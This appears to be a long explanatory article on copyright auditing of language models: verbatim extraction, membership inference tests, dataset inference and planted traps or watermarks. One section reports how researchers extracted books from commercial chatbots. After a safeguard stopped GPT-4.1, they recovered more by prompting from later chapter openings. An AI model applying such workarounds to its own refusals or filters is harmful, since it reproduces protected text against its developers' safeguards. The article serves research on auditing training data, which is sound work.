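Companies train their chatbots to hold conversations rather than continue a text, and they add safeguards against reciting copyrighted work. They also usually don't release the probabilities. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether extraction works despite these obstacles by trying to get 13 books out of four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The other two did not comply at first, but their safeguards sometimes failed.

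The researchers had no probabilities to compare, so they relied on long matches. Their software finds every run of words that appears in both the book and the output, in the same order. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. The gaps must be of similar length in both texts, and the words inside them do not count toward the total. For example, two matching runs of 60 and 55 words with four altered words between them count as one match of 115 words. If twelve altered words separated them, the software would not join them and would discard both, since each is shorter than 100 words.

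The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most combinations of book and model yielded 10 percent or less of the book, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by how much they have memorized.

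The control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models got past the first step with it. The counting method also excludes imitation. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the novel's characters and plot in its own words, and scored zero. That output doesn't count as extraction, although it resembles the book and the model presumably learned the story from somewhere.

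### Between storing everything and storing nothing

Nicholas Carlini, who led some of the first studies of memorization, writes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they don't. Authors who sue tend to describe a model as a machine that stores copies of their books, while companies say it contains only statistical correlations.

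Cooper's September 2026 note on misconceptions is mainly a critique of one paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), that seems to support the authors' side. The paper reports that fine-tuned versions of commercial models can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. The researchers gave the models a detailed summary of each passage and collected 100 attempts at writing it out. They counted every run of five or more words that also occurred somewhere in the book.

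Cooper's main objections are that five words are far too few, since a phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from many sources, and that the summaries supply names, events and distinctive words, which a capable model can recombine without having memorized the passage. The paper removes only overlaps of five or more consecutive words between the prompt and the output. It reports coverage of 20 to 51 percent in 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, even though no single attempt in those 24 matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

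Cooper helped develop the competing measures, but the criticism is convincing because the paper doesn't run the same count on novels published after training, which is the obvious control. The closest comparison was a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories instead of real books. It still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the paper describes as near-zero extraction. Cooper accepts that the paper's long matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine. They show that the models memorized parts of these books, but they don't show that the models memorized 85 percent of them.

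Models do store some text. When Llama 3.1 70B is given the opening words of *Harry Potter* and writes out the other 300 pages, that text must come from the weights, because the prompt does not contain it. Whether such weights are legally a copy of the novel is a separate question. How much a model has memorized has to be measured for each book and each model, so an author cannot rely on what researchers extracted from someone else's novel.

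### When the model does not produce the text

A failed attempt at extraction is very weak evidence that the text was missing from the corpus. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the first table, but hardly any of it could be extracted. Among the Wikipedia passages known to be in OLMo 2's corpus, more than 99 percent failed the 50-token test. If the editor starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that her article was in the corpus, and her test succeeds as rarely as that one did, a failure should lower her estimate only to 49.8 percent.

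The test may also miss an article that the model has memorized. The book study by Cooper and colleagues found coverage of about 12.5 percent for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with prefixes of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 percent with prefixes of 800 tokens. An editor might therefore fail if she supplies two sentences of the article but succeed if she supplies half of it, though she would have to supply the same amount of each comparison article.

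Refusals and filters are also a problem with commercial chatbots. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the book by making further attempts from the openings of later chapters.

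## Testing whether one document was used in training

Training on the *Courier*'s article may have slightly raised the probability the model assigns to it, even if the model cannot reproduce it. Membership inference is a statistical test for such traces, usually based on the log-probabilities of the document's tokens. For services that don't report these, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes sampling several continuations of the document's opening and measuring how closely they match the actual continuation.

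### Three scores

The simplest score is the average log-probability per token, which is the document's log-probability divided by its number of tokens:

L(d) = log p(x₁…xₙ) / n

Training on a document raises this score, but predictable text scores high anyway. A legal disclaimer that was not in the training data can easily score higher than a news article that was.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced a score called Min-K%, which ignores the easy tokens:

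Min-K%(d) = average log-probability of the K percent of tokens with the lowest probability

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" scores a text by the average log-probability of its K% least likely tokens, with K set to 20. The method is based on the idea that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probability, such as an odd name, and that training on the text raises their probability. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, eight with a log-probability of −0.5 and two with −6 and −8. Its average is −1.8 and its Min-20% score is −7. If training raises the two least likely tokens to −4 and −6, the average rises by only 0.4 but the Min-20% score rises by 2. However, documents also differ greatly in how unlikely their least likely words are, whether or not the model trained on them.

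A reference model, which did not train on the document, helps to separate the two effects:

R(d) = L(d) under the target model − L(d) under the reference model

The disclaimer is predictable for both models, so its difference is close to zero. An article that only the target trained on should have a positive difference. The comparison works well only if the two models are alike in every other respect.

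LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, goes further by using many reference models, some trained with the document and some without. The tester looks at how the document scores in each group, then asks which group the target model's score s fits better:

LiRA(d) = log p(s | models trained on d) − log p(s | models not trained on d)

Each document is then judged by its own standard. But few outsiders can afford to train even one large reference model, let alone dozens.

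### How early tests misled

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which the models had very likely trained on, and 394 pages created from 2023 onward, which the models could not have seen. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on this collection, called WikiMIA, compared with 0.67 for the average log-probability. The researchers then used Min-K% to test whether GPT-3 had trained on excerpts from 100 of the books in Books3. The test flagged more than half of the excerpts for nearly 90 percent of the books.

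A page about an event in 2023 tends to mention 2023, so its text alone can suggest that it was written too late to be in the training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that look only at the text, without using the model. On WikiMIA, checking the dates in each page caught 52.3 percent of the training documents at a 5 percent false-positive rate. A classifier that learned which words were typical of training and non-training documents caught 94.7 percent, while the best published membership test caught 43.2 percent. Such blind methods did better than the best published tests on all eight datasets in the study.

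Narrowing the gap in dates does not fully solve the problem. Research papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

Min-K% may have measured more than dates, but these evaluations could not show that it did, and the result for GPT-3 has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues chose their threshold to separate books that ChatGPT had memorized from books first published in 2023. Das and colleagues' word classifier separated those two groups slightly better than Min-K% did, without querying GPT-3. Every book in Books3 is older than 2023, so the threshold might have flagged many of them even if GPT-3 had never trained on them.

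### Letting chance decide

A fair evaluation has to choose at random which documents the model trains on. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a set of web documents. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models, far more than a real tester could train. When the target model was trained once on each document, with the usual amount of data for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference. They also found no correlation between LiRA's success and whether a model could reproduce its training text, so LiRA may still be worth running on a document that an extraction test fails to recover.

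*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) used random assignment in a real developer's training recipe. The researchers repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens after pretraining on 4 trillion. They started from Ai2's own checkpoint and used the same text in the same order, but replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens with their own documents. Ai2's official model from the original run, which they call the twin, therefore shows what their model would have been like without those documents.

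The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers from the arXiv repository, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model before the run. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The researchers also searched Ai2's training data for text from the documents that were supposed to be new to the model, and replaced 156 candidates that shared a passage of 40 words or more with that data.

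They then measured how much more probable each document had become, and compared the two documents in each pair:

gain(d) = L(d) under the new model − L(d) under the twin

effect = gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)

The partner is needed because training on research papers makes other research papers more probable too. Papers that neither model had trained on became about 4.3 percent more probable per token, while inserting a paper into the training data added only about 2.3 percent. Someone who compared the two models without looking at the held-out papers would mistake the general increase for the effect of inserting the paper.

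### What one exposure leaves behind

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on a new document exactly once. On average, this made each of the document's tokens about 2.2 percent more probable, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. Training clearly leaves a trace, but the effect varies widely between pairs, with a standard deviation (0.0309) larger than its average (0.0221). With the twin as the reference model, the test has an AUC of 0.767 and detects 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

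Perfect twins exist only in experiments, so Banaei and colleagues also tried weaker references. The last column of the table applies to testing a whole collection of documents.

| Reference model | AUC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | – |
| Ai2's checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
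| Ai2's run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Without a reference model, Min-K% has an AUC of 0.527 and the average log-probability has an AUC of 0.519. Once the documents in each pair are equally predictable, these scores barely distinguish them. The third row shows that a tester doesn't need the exact order of the data, which is encouraging, but the test still requires the developer's recipe and training corpus. For a closed commercial model, a tester probably wouldn't have anything as good as the second row.

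A single threshold for all documents also hides a large difference between kinds of text. Research papers that weren't used in training tend to score high because of spillover from other papers, which raises the threshold for everything else. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the share of training documents they caught rose from 3.8 to 16.5 percent. The share was 52 percent for Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 percent for full research papers.

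They gained more by taking into account how noisy each document's score is:

standardized score = R(d) / (s / √m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the token-by-token differences between the two models, and m is the number of tokens, reduced somewhat because the differences at neighboring tokens tend to be correlated. With this score and separate thresholds, the test detected 31.4 percent. These gains depend on having unused documents of the same kind to set each threshold. The researchers had planned only the plain difference R(d) and added the other analyses later, so the higher figures need confirming on another model.

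The *Courier*'s editor would also have only the article as it appears on her website, not the developer's cleaned version. When Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as source code in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and scored the same papers as text taken from PDF files, the effect was only about a third as large. Scoring more text doesn't necessarily make up for this. For long papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

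### Repetition and later training

Repeating a document in the training data makes it much easier to detect. In the twin study, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test detected about 6 percent of research papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because the study had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

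The trace of a single exposure fades as training continues. Documents that the model saw in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. They were still about as detectable as later documents, because early training steps in this run changed the weights more than late ones did. The result might differ with another training schedule.

After the researchers put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, which turns a model into an assistant, 89 percent of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The documents with the strongest traces after post-training were often not the ones that had the strongest traces before.

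Tests work far better on models fine-tuned on a small dataset, where training usually repeats each example several times. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) looked only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong. They added up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities after fine-tuning and divided this by the total of the decreases. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the test caught 66.3 percent of the training passages at a 1 percent false-positive rate. On a set of news articles it caught 82.6 percent, but only 1.5 percent when they had trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. A high success rate on a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that a test will work on documents from pretraining.

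### From one document to thirteen pairs

The twin study's results are much better when the question is whether the model trained on a collection. Each pair gives a weak and noisy sign, and averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. If d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) / d)²

The first number limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the second gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting real use. Here d is 0.0221 / 0.0309, or about 0.72, which gives 12.0 pairs before rounding. Banaei and colleagues say the test needs 13 pairs. When they repeatedly drew 13 pairs at random from their data, the test succeeded 81 percent of the time.

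Anyone who tests a collection, whether it has 13 documents or more, first has to find a fair comparison group. When the researchers compared 13 research papers that the model had never seen with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Adding more papers would not help, because the difference between the two kinds of text remains however many papers are tested.

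### A second test on OLMo

In *OLMo-Detect*, published the same month, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose their documents after the models were trained, as the older studies had, but matched the used and unused documents on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They also searched the training corpus and dropped any supposedly unused document that overlapped with it too much. A classifier given only the words could no longer tell the two groups apart.

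The best test, with an AUC of 0.68, was one of the oldest and simplest. It relates a document's log-probability to its size after ordinary file compression. Min-K% reached 0.66, well above its 0.527 in the twin study. Banaei and colleagues note that OLMo-Detect does not match documents on how predictable they are, so part of the higher score may again come from predictable text. OLMo-Detect also covers larger models and documents that occur several times in the corpus, both of which could make detection easier. Because it used coin flips, the twin study is the more trustworthy guide to the effect of a single exposure.

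Much of the success in OLMo-Detect came from problems in purpose-built math datasets, where the better tests had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Their average was 0.62 on ordinary web pages, the closest match to the *Courier*'s article. Average scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights but hardly changed between 13 billion and 32 billion.

The researchers also replaced the matched training documents with random ones to test the effect of a careless comparison. Some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. A poorly chosen comparison group can therefore make a useless test look good or hide a real signal.

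### How many accusations are right

Suppose a publisher has 10,000 documents and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. With the twin as reference, a single threshold and a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test catches 3.8 percent of the used documents, or 38. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 unused ones. Only 38 of the 128 flagged documents, about 30 percent, were used in training.

That result depends on a reference model nobody outside the experiment could have. With Ai2's earlier checkpoint, the test would flag 13 used documents and 90 unused ones. About 13 percent of those flags would be correct, hardly better than the 10 percent from picking documents at random. The standardized score with separate thresholds and the twin would flag 404 documents, 314 of them (78 percent) correctly.

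Banaei and colleagues calculated that if only 0.2 percent of the candidate documents were in the training data, more than 99 percent of the plain test's flags would be wrong. They also tried to identify individual training documents while keeping the expected share of false identifications to 5 percent. Even when half of the candidates were training documents, they could not identify any with the plain score.

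*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar problem with LiRA. When LiRA flagged a document as training data, it was nearly always right under the usual favorable conditions, but much less often when few of the tested documents had been used in training and the developer had taken standard steps against overfitting. The ranking of documents remained informative, but the few with the highest scores, which a publisher would want to cite as evidence, changed from run to run.

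### When the model saw a similar text

So far, an unused document has meant one with no close copies in the corpus. News articles usually have close copies, and some of the forty rewrites of the *Courier*'s story presumably kept whole sentences.

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four situations, according to whether the training data contained the exact document and whether it contained near-duplicates. The usual test compares a model trained on the document with one trained on neither the document nor its near-duplicates. The researchers took 200 news stories that had appeared in several versions and fine-tuned many copies of a Pythia model on different combinations. They set LiRA's threshold in the usual way, for a 1 percent false-positive rate. When a story was absent from the training data but its near-duplicates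 were present, LiRA wrongly classified the story as training data 99.7 percent of the time. This problem did not occur for stories without near-duplicates.

If q is the share of unused documents that have near-duplicates in the corpus, the real false-positive rate is

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 99.7%

If q is only 10 percent, that comes to about 11 percent instead of 1 percent. The signal was unusually strong in this experiment because the models were fine-tuned. Near-duplicates would raise scores less in pretraining, but any signal strong enough to identify a document could also lead a test to mistake a near-duplicate for that document.

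Removing duplicates from the corpus did not prevent false positives. The researchers deleted versions that were at least 80 percent alike by a standard measure of shared wording and retrained the models. The less similar versions that remained still produced false positives more than 90 percent of the time, compared with the test's nominal rate of 5 percent. Paraphrases with few words in common did so only 10 percent of the time, so the test responds mostly to wording rather than content.

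The exact text does leave a trace beyond that of its near-duplicates. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia passages, an auditor who calibrated the test on models trained on the near-duplicates could tell almost perfectly whether the exact passage had also been in the training data. But this requires knowing which near-duplicates were in the corpus, and anyone who knows that could probably search the corpus for the document.

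After their retraining experiment with deleted passages, Liu and colleagues suggested that membership tests could test for a group of similar texts rather than a single text. A positive result would then have the same limit for the *Courier*'s editor as a successful extraction, because it would not show that the developer had taken the article from her site.

### When the developer rewrites the text

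A developer that expects to be tested could paraphrase its data before training on it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, describe this as a contest between a prosecutor, who presents a text and a test score; an accused developer, who may have paraphrased the text before training on it; and a judge, who has to decide without seeing the training data. They require that paraphrasing the text not change the verdict.

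To see whether existing tests meet this requirement, the researchers had language models write three paraphrases of each prose passage. They kept the one that best balanced similar meaning with few shared words, using a separate model's internal activity to measure similarity of meaning. They left headings, citations and code unchanged. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on either the original documents or the paraphrases, and ran eight tests using the original wording.

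When only a small add-on to the model was trained, paraphrasing lowered the average AUC from about 0.68 to 0.58. Comparison with a reference model was the best method in both cases, but the share of documents it detected at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell from 12–20 percent to 3–8 percent. Also removing names, numbers and dates lowered the average AUC to about 0.53. The developer would lose little by paraphrasing, since language models used as graders rated the answers of models trained on paraphrases at least as highly as those of models trained on the originals.

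When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the tests still partly worked even after paraphrasing, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. They argue that this isn't enough for a verdict, because rewriting changes the scores and the judge doesn't know where to set the threshold. This is a convincing argument against relying on a score alone, but it doesn't establish what courts require.

If the *Courier*'s article reached the corpus only as another model's rewrite, the editor's test may miss it, even if the developer was not trying to hide anything. Ertan and colleagues suggest that a tester could score many paraphrases of the disputed text and combine the results, but they have not yet tried this.

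## Testing a whole collection and planting marks in advance

The *Courier*'s editor may never find out whether a model trained on her article about the pump. But she has thousands of other articles, and a developer that crawled her site probably took many of them. Suppose a membership test scores a training article above a comparable unused one 55 percent of the time. For a single pair of articles, that is barely better than chance. Over 1,000 pairs, the training article should score higher about 550 times. Chance alone would give about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 16, and would give 550 or more less than once in a thousand tries. The twin study could work with 13 pairs because it pooled many weak signals in this way.

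But the unused articles have to be comparable, because pooling also adds up any other difference between the two groups. This is why the twin study's test failed when it compared research papers with Stack Exchange posts.

### Dataset inference

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) turned pooling into a procedure for language models. An author who suspects a developer of training on their work brings the case to a trusted third party that can obtain the model's log-probabilities.

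1. The author supplies the disputed texts and a private set of similar texts that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The third party splits each set into parts A and B.
2. It computes 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts, including Min-K% and comparisons with reference models. Many of the 52 are variants of one another.
3. It fits a formula that weights the scores so as to separate the disputed texts from the private ones as well as possible.
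4. It applies the formula to the B parts and uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check whether the two sets still differ.

The method needs separate parts because a formula with 52 inputs will always find some accidental difference in the texts it was fitted to. It also needs weights, since no single score worked on every kind of text.

The researchers tried this on Pythia models and the 20 parts of the Pile, the public collection on which those models were trained. The Pile's makers had set aside random documents from each part, which allowed a fair comparison. The method identified the training data in all 20 parts when given 1,000 texts, and about 100 were enough for more than half of the parts. It produced no false positives when both sets consisted of documents not used in training. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which is a lenient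 threshold for an accusation, but many of their p-values were far lower.

Few authors have a random split like the Pile's. Without one, a test can pick up differences between texts that have nothing to do with training. Maini and colleagues compared unused Wikipedia text from the Pile with Wikipedia pages written after 2023. The models had trained on neither, yet Min-K% separated the two with an AUC of 0.7. Comparing texts by the same author doesn't solve the problem either. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a measurable difference between one blogger's posts in the training data and randomly held-out posts by the same blogger.

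That paper's solution is to generate the comparison set. A generator trained on the author's texts is given the beginning of each one and writes a new ending, and the tester compares the real endings with the synthetic ones. A model may predict machine-written text better or worse than human writing, so a second step tries to correct for that difference. It is hard to verify on a closed model that the correction is good enough. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tests both the original method and the synthetic version, and identifies distribution shift and scale as the ways such tests fail.

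Neither version works on a service that reveals no log-probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the model's outputs, but it doesn't work if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

### Limiting false accusations in a list

Dataset inference gives one answer for the whole collection. A publisher usually also wants a list of the articles the developer used, and most entries on such a list can be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

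Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, instead limit the false identification rate, which is the expected share of unused documents among those on the list. They first give each disputed document a p-value by ranking its score among documents known to be unused, as in the editor's extraction test. They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method from statistics. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with the limit

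k / m × target rate

Suppose there are ten disputed articles and the target rate is 10 percent. The table shows the five smallest p-values, and the other five are all above 0.3.

| k | p-value | Limit | p-value × 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.180 |

The procedure finds the last row in which the p-value is within its limit and flags every article up to and including that row. Here that is row 3, so it flags three articles, including the one in row 2, whose p-value exceeds its limit.

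The last column shows the researchers' improvement, which multiplies every p-value by the estimated share of unused articles. Unused articles have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while training articles have mostly small ones, so nearly all p-values close to 1 belong to unused articles. If there are only 60 percent as many p-values close to 1 as an even spread would produce, about 60 percent of the articles were unused. Multiplying every p-value by 0.6 increases the list to four articles.

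On WikiMIA with a target error rate of 5 percent, the method's actual rate for a Pythia model was 4.9 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for an earlier method. But a stricter target shortens the list, so the method finds fewer of the training documents. With a target of 10 percent, it found at most 5.9 percent of them in a comparison covering three models and three scores. When the researchers allowed half the list to be wrong, it found 86 percent in one case.

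The guarantee holds for large collections, but only if the comparison documents resemble the disputed documents that the developer didn't use. WikiMIA meets this condition because all its unused pages date from 2023 or later. A newspaper's archive doesn't meet it if the comparison documents are recent news articles, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because the disputed articles that the developer skipped are as old as the ones it used. This difference in dates could fill the list with false accusations despite the guarantee.

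Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November, combine tests of single documents, whole collections and lists. They split each document into chunks and combine several membership scores for each chunk, using a formula learned from documents whose status they know. Each chunk gets a p-value, and the document's score is the average of

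cot(π × p)

over its chunks. This is about 318 for a p-value of 0.001 and zero for 0.5. If one chunk in eight has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the document scores about 40, which is very high. A plain average of the p-values would be 0.44, which looks like nothing. The formula therefore preserves a strong trace in a single passage.

The researchers compute a document's p-value by ranking its score among those of unused documents, then use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to choose which documents to list. To test the whole collection, they measure how much its scores differ from those of the unused documents. They then shuffle the documents between the two groups many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one.

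The table shows results for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of them from the training data. The target for false identifications was 10 percent.

| Documents | Collections detected | Training documents listed |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers, from pretraining | 75–100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, fine-tuned for ten passes | 97–100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuned for two passes | 100% | about 75% |

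The list included only 11 to 13 percent of the research papers in a collection, even when all of them came from the training data. A publisher could have good evidence that a developer used its archive and still be unable to name most of the articles used.

An outsider would probably do worse, because learning the formula requires documents that the developer is known to have trained on. On the research papers, the learned formula had an AUC of about 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the average log-probability. Results also depended on the comparison set. When the researchers included too many long medical answers in it, the share of false identifications exceeded the 10 percent target in collections with few training documents.

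### Can a membership test prove anything?

All these methods estimate their error rates from other documents. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't be done soundly for a commercial model. Measuring how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer used a text would require training the model many times without that text and counting how often the test still flags it. Outsiders have only the finished model, so researchers use substitutes, and the paper objects to each of them.

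- *Documents written after training ended* differ in date and topic.
- *Documents from just before and just after the cutoff* are more alike, but the developer may have crawled the site a year earlier and used none of them. Published cutoff dates are also unreliable, since some developers add later data.
- *Unpublished drafts* are usually less polished than the final version. Publication also changes what other people write.

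The last objection is that a model can favor the published text without having trained on it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him. Comparing the published text with the Leo Osborne version would then wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novel.

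The argument is convincing for texts that nobody chose at random, and it explains why the twin study could measure its error rates, because a coin flip had decided which documents went in. A high membership score can still be a reason to demand the developer's records. The Harry Potter objection applies when the score comes from independent reports about the same pump, but not when it comes from a copied paragraph on another site, since the editor counts copies of her reporter's wording.

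Zhang and colleagues accept random marks, watermarked text and extraction as sound evidence. They estimate the error rate of extraction as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, and they are not all equally likely, so this estimate also rests on judgment. For a long passage, however, a coincidence would be extremely unlikely even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a billion.

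### Marks with a known error rate

With a planted mark, the publisher supplies the missing randomness. The editor draws 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one at random to put in her articles, and keeps the other 999 secret. After a new model comes out, she ranks all 1,000 by their log-probabilities. If the model never saw the published string, nothing distinguishes it from the others, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. In general,

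false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of strings and the test counts any of the top k places as a detection. This holds for any model, however the developer trained it.

The draw must be random. The string must also not affect what other people write, so it should be meaningless and hidden from readers. The editor also has to show that she did not make up the 999 alternatives afterwards, choosing ones that score badly. She can do this by logging a hash of the full list and of her choice before publication.

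If the editor plants several marks, no single one has to rank first among its alternatives. With 20 marks, each with its own alternatives, about one should land in the top 5 percent by luck. Five or more would do so by luck only about 0.3 percent of the time. Such a result shows that the marked text was in the training corpus, though it may have come from a site that copied the *Courier*'s pages.

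### How strong a mark has to be

The known error rate protects the developer but doesn't ensure that the test detects anything. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted computer-generated sequences into thousands of public-domain books. A partner team then included the books in the 3 trillion tokens used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The table shows the AUC of a test that used a reference model to tell planted sequences from similar unused ones.

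| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Training covered each book twice, so the model processed the most frequent traps 2,000 times. Even those ranked above only about three quarters of the alternatives on average, or roughly 250th out of 1,000. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a publisher would need about seven different traps of this strength for an 80 percent chance of detection at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Less predictable sequences worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for the least predictable. Larger models tend to memorize more, so fewer copies might be enough for them.

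Software that removes repeated passages can easily find a thousand identical copies. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye therefore replaced a few tokens in each copy. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each with ten copies of a 100-token trap. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and changing four tokens per copy lowered it only to 0.87. With 32 tokens changed, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Ten copies were enough because the model was fine-tuned on a small dataset, so that number may not apply to pretraining.

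A watermark spreads the mark through the text itself. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, which the publisher can detect by counting green words in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected the preference when 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. That share is feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset, but 5 percent of a pretraining corpus the size of OLMo 2's would be 230 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published.

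### Random strings that are already there

Planted marks cannot help with models that already exist. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) noticed that many documents already contain random strings, such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Anyone who knows a string's format can generate as many others like it as they want.

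For each real string, the researchers generated 127 others and ranked all 128 by combining several membership scores. If the model never saw the documents, the real strings should be spread evenly across the 128 ranks, and a standard test checks whether they are. With 100 real strings from each source, the p-value was 0.0031 or lower for every part of the training data they tested, on three Pythia models and OLMo 7B. For documents not used in training, the p-value ranged from 0.066 to 0.96.

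The alternatives must match the real format exactly, because even using capitals instead of lowercase letters can produce false positives. Independence can also fail when a string appears on many websites, as the hash of a popular file or the address of a well-known wallet does. The test then shows only that the model saw the string somewhere. A publisher therefore needs strings that appeared only on its own pages, and most newspapers will have few of those.

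| Mark | Amount that worked in tests | Deduplication and filtering | Cost to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical traps | 1,000 copies of 100 tokens, read twice | Survive removal of duplicate documents and common quality filters, but not removal of repeated passages | None if hidden in a web page's code. Printed in an average book from the study, they would double its length. |
| Varied traps | 10 copies of 100 tokens, in fine-tuning | With four well-spaced changes, generally escape removal of exact repeats of 50 tokens or more | The same per copy |
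| Watermark | 5 percent of the training text | No repeated passage to remove, but a developer's paraphrase could weaken it | A language model chooses some of the words |
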